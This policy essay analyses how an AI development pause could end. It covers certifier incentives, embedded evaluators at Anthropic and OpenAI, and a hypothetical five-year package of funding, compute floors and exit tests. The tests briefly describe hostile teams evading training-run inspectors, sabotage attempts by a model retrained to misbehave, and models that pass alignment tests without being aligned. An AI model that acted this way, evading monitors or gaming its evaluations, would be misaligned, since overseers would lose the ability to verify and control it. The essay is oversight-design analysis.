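The new condition is better than the original one, which would have ended the suspension on the day the policy appeared and left researchers with rules but nobody to review their proposals. The Sanders data centre bill has the same weakness as the original condition. But the officials who were late with the policy were able to add two more tasks before the suspension could end, and a government that wanted to keep a restriction indefinitely could keep adding tasks.

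The deadline for the guidance is uncertain because the policy gives agencies 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. The shorter period would end on 17 November 2026 and the longer one on 16 January 2027. NIH used the shorter period in its notice. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for researchers with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance.

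### Testing the process before the pause ends

A government can require a review process to pass a test without having to measure the risk of a disaster. Before lifting the 2014 pause, the health department could have given NIH staff 50 old proposals, including 15 that independent experts had judged risky enough for the panel. It could have required the staff to refer at least 13 of those 15 and no more than five of the other 35. This test would have shown, before any funding resumed, whether the staff were reading "reasonably anticipate" too narrowly. Without the limit of five, staff could have passed by referring everything, and the 2025 list is an example of a restriction that caught the wrong projects.

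An AI pause could use the same kind of test for an agency that approves new models. Testers would prepare some harmless models and some with deliberately hidden dangerous abilities, and the agency would have to tell them apart. Its staff should not know which models were tests, or they might examine them more carefully than usual. A good result would be evidence that the agency could catch those particular dangers in models of that strength. The agency would have to repeat the test as models improved.

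The agency would also need a way to decide on exemptions during the pause. NIH's exemptions after 2014 let some useful research continue through three years of deliberation, but the tuberculosis researchers of 2025 had no one to ask. In an AI pause, a hospital might want to retrain a large model that reads scans, or a safety team might need a training run above the limit. If the law gave such applicants a right to a decision within, say, 60 days, a late policy would do less damage. But each exemption would weaken the pressure to finish the policy, because the people with the strongest reasons to complain would already have permission to continue.

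## Who certifies that exit conditions are met

Someone has to set the test that ends a pause and decide whether it has been met. The health department did both when the virus research pause ended in 2017. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had gone further between 2012 and 2014. It halted its own licensing, did the work needed to resume, and then approved that work.

### A regulator that approved its own work

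Before the commission licenses a reactor, it has to consider what will happen to the spent fuel. For decades it relied on a general finding that plants could store the fuel safely until a permanent repository opened. It renewed the finding in December 2010, after the Obama administration had abandoned Yucca Mountain. Several states, environmental groups and a Native American tribe then sued.

The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the finding in June 2012, in *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The commission had not considered what would happen if no repository ever opened. It had judged the danger of storage pool leaks by looking at past leaks, and had dismissed pool fires as unlikely without estimating the harm one would cause. In August the commission said it would issue no final reactor licences until it addressed the ruling. A month later it gave its staff two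 years to write a new environmental study and rule.

They finished the study on time. It covered fuel storage for 60 years after a reactor's licence ended, for another century, and indefinitely, and found that the environmental effects would mostly be small. On 26 August 2014 the commissioners approved the study and the rule and ordered licensing to resume. The chair, Allison Macfarlane, dissented in part because the study assumed that somebody would look after the fuel forever.

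Opponents sued again and lost in June 2016. The judges asked whether the commission had considered the right questions and explained its answers reasonably, which is a lower bar than getting the answers right.

The process worked fairly well for a body judging itself, largely because outsiders could take it to court. The first lawsuit forced the commission to study dangers it had skipped. The halt also put little pressure on the commission, since a reactor can keep running on an expired licence if its owner applied for renewal early enough. But the second ruling came 21 months after licensing resumed. If a court found a similar mistake 21 months after AI training restarted, a dangerous model might already exist, so a court would need to hear objections before the restrictions ended.

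### What a certifier stands to gain or lose

A certifier can lift a pause too early or keep it for too long. Let p be the chance that the conditions are not truly met, L the loss from lifting wrongly, and C the cost of holding wrongly. Lifting has an expected loss of pL, and holding has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Lifting is therefore right when

p < C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1 percent.

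A certifier with a personal stake will use a different threshold. If it gains g when the pause ends, it will lift the pause when p is below (C + g) / (C + L). A research institute that loses 0.5, because its budget ends with the pause, will wait until p is below 0.5 percent. An auditor that gains 4, because its client can sell new models and will hire it again, will lift the pause once p is below 5 percent.

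These examples generously assume that both certifiers care about the public's whole loss. Suppose they feel only a tenth of it, so that C is 0.1 and L is 9.9, while their own stakes stay the same. The auditor now accepts a risk of 41 percent. The institute never lifts the pause, even when it is certain that the conditions are met, because it would lose 0.5 by lifting the pause and only 0.1 by keeping it. A modest private interest can therefore do great damage when the certifier doesn't have to answer for its mistakes.

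People also disagree about L. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be ten times worse, with L at 990, will want p below about 0.1 percent. Two honest certifiers with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions only because they disagree about L. A legislature could prevent that by setting the threshold itself and asking the certifier only to estimate p.

### Do agencies prolong their own work?

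The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials try to enlarge their budgets, which suggests that a body created to prepare for the end of a pause would never finish. Studies of how long agencies survive give mixed support. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 US federal organisations from 1923 still existed 50 years later. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 percent of agencies created after 1946 had been closed by 1997. Neither figure shows whether officials prolonged a task, since some agencies survive because their task is permanent.

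Past restrictions are more direct evidence. The nuclear commission met its own deadline, and NIH saw the 2014 virus pause through to its end. But both agencies would have continued to exist whether or not the restriction lasted, and both wanted the restricted activity to resume. The White House science office was 321 days late with its virus policy, and California's Energy Commission has never made the finding that would allow new reactors. Neither depended on the restriction for its budget, so self-preservation doesn't explain the delays well.

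A closer parallel is the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, whose staff would end their own programme by succeeding. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. Countries had to show at least two years of active searching without a case, and a separate commission of experts certified eradication in December 1979. The campaign finished its work, but one success with outside certification can't show what a body would do if it certified itself.

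It is plausible, but far from proven, that staff at an AI preparation institute would delay finishing their work to keep their funding. An easy remedy would be a law guaranteeing the institute's budget for, say, three years after the pause, so that staff would have much less to lose by finishing. If a levy on training funded the institute, staff could instead be biased toward ending the pause early.

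### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

The evidence on paid auditors is stronger. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists ran in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. About half of the 473 factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy.

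Auditors hired in the usual way reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. The researchers made all the changes together, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fixed fee. The improvement also depended on someone being able to measure the same chimney again. Rechecking a judgement that a model is aligned would be much harder.

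### Governments and expert panels

A government could be biased even if no company paid it. New models could bring growth, tax revenue and an advantage over a rival country before the next election, while a catastrophe might not happen until another government was in office. Its incentives would then resemble those of the auditor that gains 4 and feels a tenth of the loss. In a country where AI was unpopular, ministers could have the opposite bias and keep a pause in place after its exit conditions had been met.

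Taxes fund government testing institutes, so the companies they test aren't their clients, but ministers still control what they work on. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 as its priorities changed. That June, the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An institute that certified exit conditions would need a fixed remit and leaders whom a minister couldn't easily dismiss.

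Members of an expert panel may have no money at stake, but they have reputations to protect. Everyone will know who signed if the panel approves a model that causes a disaster, while hardly anyone will blame a particular member if it holds a safe model back for a year. This should make panels cautious, though friendships and past jobs in the industry could make them lenient. Whoever appoints the members can choose which influence is stronger.

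### Evaluators inside AI companies

The nearest thing to an AI certifier today is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company. Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators for every frontier developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, had started work there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

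The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the longer extracts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
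|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One report, covering released models only |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in agreed categories, and decides what falls into each | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |

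OpenAI's terms are much narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell the public if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

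OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The point about standards is fair, and no law required OpenAI to let anyone in. But an assessor with narrow access may be unable to certify anything. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's warning that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

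Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which is closer to consulting than to certification. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. A certifier that might be bought by the company it judges would have a large financial stake in their relationship.

Payment terms also vary. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and has to approve the staff. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. But it works with the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would have reason to want a pause to end.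 Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and aims to publish a proposal on government support by 15 December.

### What the first assessments could show

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that the risk from automated AI research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

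Outsiders could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version, Anthropic refused. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to the committee that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

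Better publication rights did not make the evidence more public. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review or redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under those terms and had nothing redacted, but it was based only on an internal report. The November assessment drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. An evaluator with deeper access sees more that a company wants to hide. A certifier will therefore probably need a second audience that can read everything, such as a government office with security clearance.

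SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR could be an effective check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants might require METR to withdraw. METR's published disagreements are some evidence against capture, but they don't address another of Gyges's objections, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. But American bank examiners work for public agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't decide which of its records they may see.

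In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is too early to talk about auditing and verification. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. Most of companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. If she is right, a certifier appointed now would have nothing precise to certify, and measurement methods should be among the first deliverables of a pause.

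### A panel of risk assessors

The AI Futures Project would have the government appoint several outside assessors, each with employee-level access to every frontier company. The assessors would estimate the risk a company would create over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for each company. A company might have to stay below, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

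That limit is very high. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42 percent (1 − 0.99^54). By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project chose the limit because it thinks the United States, acting alone and trying to stay ahead of China, might only cut the risk from about 75 percent to 40 percent. If other countries joined a pause, its members should be able to require a far lower risk before ending it.

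The weights could decide the result. Suppose three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 5 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.9 percent and the company has to slow down. If the government instead weights the estimates at 50, 40 and 10 percent respectively, the average falls to 0.8 percent and the company can proceed. A law should therefore fix the weights before anyone has made an estimate.

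An advantage of the panel is that a company could lower its score with any real safety measure, even one that made its models less efficient. But the AI Futures Project doubts that the panel could resist pressure from companies, and warns that a government could use the panel to punish a company it disliked. Nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased, whereas an inspector who ignored a breach of a compute floor would leave a false number in the records. The panel would also need assessors willing to give figures, and METR's published reviews have mostly avoided doing so.

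### How hard safety research is to judge

Plans to use AI for alignment research would produce far more work than people could read, so a certifier would be tempted to let AI systems judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well they might do this by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

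Guessing would score 50 percent on average, and with only 92 pairs, luck could move the score by about 10 points either way, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models that can prove famous theorems are still poor judges of which safety research is worth doing.

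The human score is hardly reassuring either, since people disagreed with the labels on nearly one pair in four. If three people judged each pair independently and the majority decided, agreement would rise to about 87 percent. But experts who trained together tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a majority vote less helpful. The labels are also experts' opinions, so a judge could agree with them and still be wrong. Finished research might be easier for a certifier to judge than proposals because it comes with results, but the certifier would also have to decide whether those results apply to stronger models.

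### Comparing the remedies

The smallpox commission separated the people who did the work from those who judged it, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. This separation is harder in AI because the people best able to judge a frontier model have often worked for AI companies or hope to. Requiring certifiers to wait a few years before taking an industry job would help, but it would make them harder to recruit.

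Fixed pay from a central pool deals with the auditor's 4 if the contract is the same length whatever the auditor decides. It doesn't address friendships or beliefs. For those, a government could use several certifiers with different backgrounds. Suppose each one wrongly approves unfinished work 10 percent of the time and correctly approves finished work 80 percent of the time. If two must agree, they wrongly approve unfinished work only 1 percent of the time, but they approve finished work just 64 percent of the time. A majority of three wrongly approves unfinished work 2.8 percent of the time and approves finished work 90 percent of the time. These figures assume that the certifiers' errors are independent, which they would not be if all the certifiers depended on the same redacted evidence.

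Tests set in advance protect a certifier from pressure to lower the standard at the last moment, but the METR assessment shows that the law would have to fix the method of measurement as well as the number. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In METR's own later analysis of benchmark scores, the main estimate was 1.9, but different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. If an exit condition had used a limit of 2, the choice of assumption would have decided whether it was met.

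It would also have to specify what the certifier tests. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has pointed out that the software around a weaker model can let it outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reports. A company could pass a test with a bare model and then add software that made it more dangerous.

Publishing a dissent takes almost no effort. Macfarlane's objection showed readers which assumption in the nuclear study to examine. Brinsa notes that METR's team wasn't unanimous about the speed-up, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. A single agreed number would have hidden both the disagreement and the uncertainty. But a dissent is much less useful if the company can redact the evidence behind it.

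Finally, the law needs a default in case the certifier never decides. If the pause continues by default, a certifier that wants it to last can prolong it by delaying. If it ends by default, companies gain by withholding records until time runs out. The model's costs can help choose between these defaults. With C at 1, L at 99 and a 10 percent chance that the conditions aren't met, holding has an expected cost of 0.9 and lifting one of 9.9, so the default for a whole pause should be to hold. For a hospital that wants to retrain a scan-reading model, L might be only 4. Holding would still have an expected cost of 0.9, but approval only 0.4, so a request left unanswered for 60 days could reasonably go ahead. To discourage delay where the default is to hold, the law could pass overdue decisions to a second certifier that already has the same access to the evidence.

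## A worked design for a five-year AI pause

This section uses a hypothetical American law for a five-year AI pause to examine how the money, the tasks and the certifiers would work together and where they would fail. No government or campaign group has proposed this package. Its size depends partly on what governments already spend, which is very little.

### Current budgets

| Public body | Latest yearly budget | Length of commitment |
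|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million | Planned to 2029/30, but ministers can move the money |
| US AI testing centre | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026 | One year |
| NIST, the US standards agency (AI research, including the testing centre) | At least $55 million in fiscal year 2026 | One year |
| ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research in many fields | £184 million in 2025/26, rising to £400 million | Planned to 2029/30, on the same terms |

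The British figures come from the science ministry (DSIT, 2025), which describes the £60 million a year as enough "to maintain current operations" and its plans as a guide. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the final year's £60 million will be worth about £55 million in 2026/27 money.

The American centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a new name that includes "Super Intelligence". Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to two former officials, its staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

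Congress set a minimum level of funding for NIST's AI research but only a maximum for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. In June a House committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for the centre until 2032, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said this was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The government is running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December, as Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes.

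Charities spend far more. The best guesses in the *AI safety funder bulletin* total about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Adding the British institute and NIST brings the 2026 total to about $1.9 billion.

Company spending is probably larger still, but nobody outside the companies knows the total. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure went to research, and safety work kept the 6 percent share it had in July, safety received about $300 million that quarter.

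### The money and the rules

The package costs $5 billion over five years, an average of $1 billion a year. The think tank IFP estimates that the American centre would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI plan. The United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of the government budget. The package costs a little more than that, but it also has to cover building inspection equipment and funding alignment research. Charities expect to give more than $1 billion in 2026, but they have no power to inspect data centres.

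Spending starts at $600 million and rises by $200 million a year to $1.4 billion, because the field couldn't use all the money at once. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that safety organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 500 full-time staff in non-technical AI safety work and estimated growth of about 30 percent a year. The package's budget grows more slowly, by an average of about 24 percent a year.

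Congress appropriates all $5 billion at the start, with no expiry date. On the first day, the Treasury pays an independent foundation the budgets for years one and two, $1.4 billion in total. At the start of years two, three and four, it pays the following year's budget. The payments continue even if the pause ends early, so that staff don't lose their jobs by finishing the work ahead of schedule.

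A 1 percent levy on AI revenue repays the Treasury. It would raise the full $5 billion if taxable revenue averaged $100 billion a year, and the Treasury bears any shortfall. Companies owe the levy as long as they own large chip clusters.

To discourage substitution, the law requires Congress to keep spending at least $55 million a year, adjusted for inflation, on NIST's AI research. For every dollar Congress cuts below that floor, $5 of levy revenue goes to the foundation instead of the Treasury.

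Each AI company must also use 10 percent of its compute for safety research in year one and 20 percent after that. Routine monitoring doesn't count as safety research, and an outside research council controls a fifth of the reserved compute. Customers need not lose anything. Gan cites one frontier laboratory whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The compute requirement is the easiest part of the package to fake, and also the largest. At OpenAI alone, 20 percent of this year's expected compute spending would be $10 billion, ten times the foundation's average budget.

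Three certifiers with seven-year terms and fixed pay see all the evidence unredacted, and two of them must agree before a task counts as finished. The testing centre can't be one of them, because the certifiers also have to judge its competence.

### Five tasks and their tests

The restrictions follow the regime in *The Closing Window* (2026). Governments cap the compute used for training, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips go only to those centres. They also restrict research that would undermine the cap. Companies may keep running existing models.

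Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. That allows time to learn, but companies wouldn't know for years what they had to build. The package instead fixes four tests at the start and postpones only the alignment test.

| Task | Who does the work | Test | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Foundation contractors and chip makers | Inspectors miss at most one of 46 forbidden training runs hidden by a hostile team, and raise false alarms on at most 5 percent of honest jobs | 25% |
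| Security | Each AI company | Government hackers spend three months trying to steal a dummy model and fail | 10% |
| Model testing | The US testing centre | Staff tell harmless models from ones with hidden dangerous abilities, without knowing which models are tests | 10% |
| Control | Companies and outside researchers | Safeguards stop all of 299 sabotage attempts by the strongest existing model, retrained to misbehave | 15% |
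| Alignment | Outside researchers | The certifiers write the test by the end of year two | 30% |

The remaining 10 percent pays for the certifiers and the hostile teams.

The numbers of trials are set to give 95 percent confidence. A system that catches only 90 percent of hidden runs has less than a 5 percent chance of missing at most one in a test of 46 runs. For control, 299 successes in a row give the same confidence that the safeguards stop at least 99 percent of attempts like those tested. Control gets the stricter standard because attempts in software are easy to repeat.

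Nobody can yet write a good alignment test. Finke sketches a few candidates, such as requiring developers to produce a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from a complete list of the concepts it uses, or one with a mathematical proof that it meets safety requirements. Finke doesn't recommend any of them, and notes that many developers consider provable safety infeasible.

Passing the first four tests triples the training limit. Raising it further also requires passing the alignment test. If the certifiers agree unanimously after year three that the alignment task is impossible, its money moves to the other work and the limit stays at triple the original until Congress sets a new condition. Companies would still have a reason to finish the first four tasks, and failing the fifth would not earn them unlimited training. If any of the first four is unfinished after five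 years, the original limit stays in place.

### Five attacks in five years

In year one, some of the foundation's money could replace other funding instead of adding to it. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for the testing centre in fiscal year 2027. If legislators see the new foundation and leave the centre at $10 million, they break no rule, because spending hasn't fallen, but preparation loses $17 million. Charities may also give less. If they cut their expected $1.8 billion by 8 percent, the fall Jones found in donations to education charities after states introduced lotteries, preparation loses another $144 million. The foundation would spend $600 million, but total spending would rise by only $439 million. If this continued for five years, about $800 million of the $5 billion would replace other money.

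Companies can also ring-fence compute. If safety work now takes about 3 percent of Anthropic's compute, a 10 percent floor should add seven percentage points, but the gain would be smaller if the company relabelled existing product testing as safety work.

In year two, a new Congress wants savings. It can't easily take back the $1 billion the foundation already holds for year three, but another $2.6 billion is still in the Treasury. Suppose Congress cancels $1 billion of that and keeps the levy. The foundation then ends the year with $2.6 billion left to spend instead of $3.6 billion.

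An even cut would take 28 percent from each task. Companies would rather protect the four tasks that raise the training limit, and the foundation's managers might agree, because those tasks are easier to show off. But protecting them completely would leave $80 million for alignment, compared with $1.08 billion under an even cut. The law should therefore require even cuts.

If Congress had taken the whole $2.6 billion, the foundation could still have kept everyone at work through year three, which is often long enough to reach the next election. The compute floor stays in place either way, because cancelling it would save the Treasury nothing.

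In year three, the companies announce that the first four tasks are done. Security and model testing pass. As evidence for verification, the companies offer ten trials of their own, in which inspectors caught every hidden run. A system that catches only 80 percent of hidden runs would get that result about one time in nine, but it would pass the full trial required by law less than one time in 2,000. In the full trial, the inspectors miss five of 46 hidden runs, and verification fails.

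Control comes closer to passing. The safeguards stop all 299 attempts, but the companies ran the attempts on last year's model, which is cheaper. Two certifiers accept the result. The third publishes a dissent, and the law gives any dissenter the right to one retest. Without the dissent, the weak result would have stood, and the limit would have risen as soon as verification, which was still unfinished, also passed.

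**Year four: harder tests.** A government that dislikes AI proposes raising the required detection rate for hidden runs from 90 to 99 percent. Proving the higher rate takes 299 trials without a miss. If each trial lasts three days and the test site can run only one at a time, testing grows from four and a half months for 46 trials to nearly two and a half years. The proposal could also follow a suspicious accident. Finke warns that someone could deliberately cause AI incidents to keep the restrictions in place.

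The package lets the certifiers tighten a test for the next increase in the limit, not for the one already under way. Verification passes the original test late in the year, but control and alignment have yet to pass theirs.

**Year five.** China, which had joined the pause, gives notice that it will leave. Finke recommends a four-month notice period because the quickest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Four months is short by the standards of other treaties, but a much longer notice period would be risky for the countries still in the pause.

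The control retest passes during those months, so the limit triples. If China is preparing to train beyond that level, the law lets American companies match China but not exceed it. The certifiers must first confirm the threat from intelligence reports, because companies would have an incentive to exaggerate it. The exit condition for alignment has then failed, but the compute floor stays in force and the foundation can spend its last $1 billion.

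| After year | Attack | Money left as planned | Money left after the attacks | Unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Substitution | $4.4 billion | $4.4 billion | 5 |
| 2 | Budget raid | $3.6 billion | $2.6 billion | 5 |
| 3 | Weak work | $2.6 billion | $1.9 billion | 3 |
| 4 | Harder tests | $1.4 billion | $1.0 billion | 2 |
| 5 | Rival leaves | $0 | $0 | 1 |

The order of the attacks favors the package. If China had never joined, the pause would probably have failed in its first year. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months, so a rival that kept its pace would reach the frozen American frontier in about that time. By then the foundation would have spent about $350 million without finishing anything.

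### Conflicts between the parts

The rule that defeated the attack in year four could also do harm. If a researcher found a way to hide training runs from the approved equipment just after it passed, the task would still count as finished under a fixed test. The law therefore needs an exception that suspends a pass if someone demonstrates a working method of evasion and the certifiers' own team can repeat it. Opponents of AI could pay people to search for such methods indefinitely, but they would have to find one that works, and that discovery would be useful.

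Paying a year ahead creates a similar problem, because it protects the foundation from Congress even when Congress has good reason to intervene. At the start of year one, the foundation holds $1.4 billion that legislators can't easily recover. In the original plan, that rises to $2.6 billion at the start of year four. If the foundation's managers fund poor research, auditors can publish that finding but can't stop the payments. The foundation could set milestones for each project and cancel those that miss them, but that relies on the same managers. Giving Congress a veto over each year's payment would restore accountability but would also make it easier for Congress to take the money for other uses.

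Timing also involves a trade-off. Gan found that an early start reduces more of the later danger, and it also means more work would be finished if a rival left the pause. But senior researchers are scarce, so much of a large first-year budget would go to weak projects. The package therefore starts with a smaller budget but reserves compute from the first day.

The safest trials would be secret, because publishing how a hostile team hid its training runs would teach real cheats how to do the same. Yet outsiders have little reason to trust a result they can't examine. The certifiers could publish the scores immediately and release the methods once new equipment has made them useless.

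The budget covers five years, but the restriction has no end date, so if the work runs late, the foundation has no money to finish it. Promising more money only if the pause runs longer would reward the foundation for failing. Paying another $500 million a year for two years, whether or not the pause had ended, would avoid both problems but add $1 billion to the cost.

### Parts that need an international agreement

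The United States could create the foundation, the levy, the spending rule and the compute floor by itself, and could run the security, model testing and control trials at home. All of these would be worth having even without a pause, and it could start them before negotiations began.

The United States leads by about seven months, so it could stop training alone only briefly. A five-year cap on training needs China's agreement, and probably that of every country able to host large clusters of AI chips. These countries would have to agree on the cap, the size at which a cluster must move into a monitored data centre, how to track chip production, and how much notice a country must give before leaving.

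The verification test is the hardest part for the two countries to share. If inspectors catch 45 of 46 hidden training runs in Texas, that is little evidence that they could do the same at a data centre in Inner Mongolia with different chips and an uncooperative owner. Each country would therefore have to let a foreign team hide training runs in some of its data centres, and the team would learn a good deal about its hardware. A neutral test site with both countries' chips would reveal less, but the results would be weaker evidence about the real sites.

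The certifiers would change too, because three Americans could not credibly tell China when to resume training. Each country could appoint one certifier and the two could choose a third, but then a single vote might decide the future of both countries' AI industries. Requiring unanimity would remove that risk and give each government a veto over raising the limit.

Each country should probably pay for its own preparation. Under a joint budget, either government could block the other's work, as in MIRI's draft treaty. With separate budgets, the two governments would only have to agree on a minimum. That minimum should count finished trials as well as money, because Chinese and American spending on alignment research is very hard to compare.
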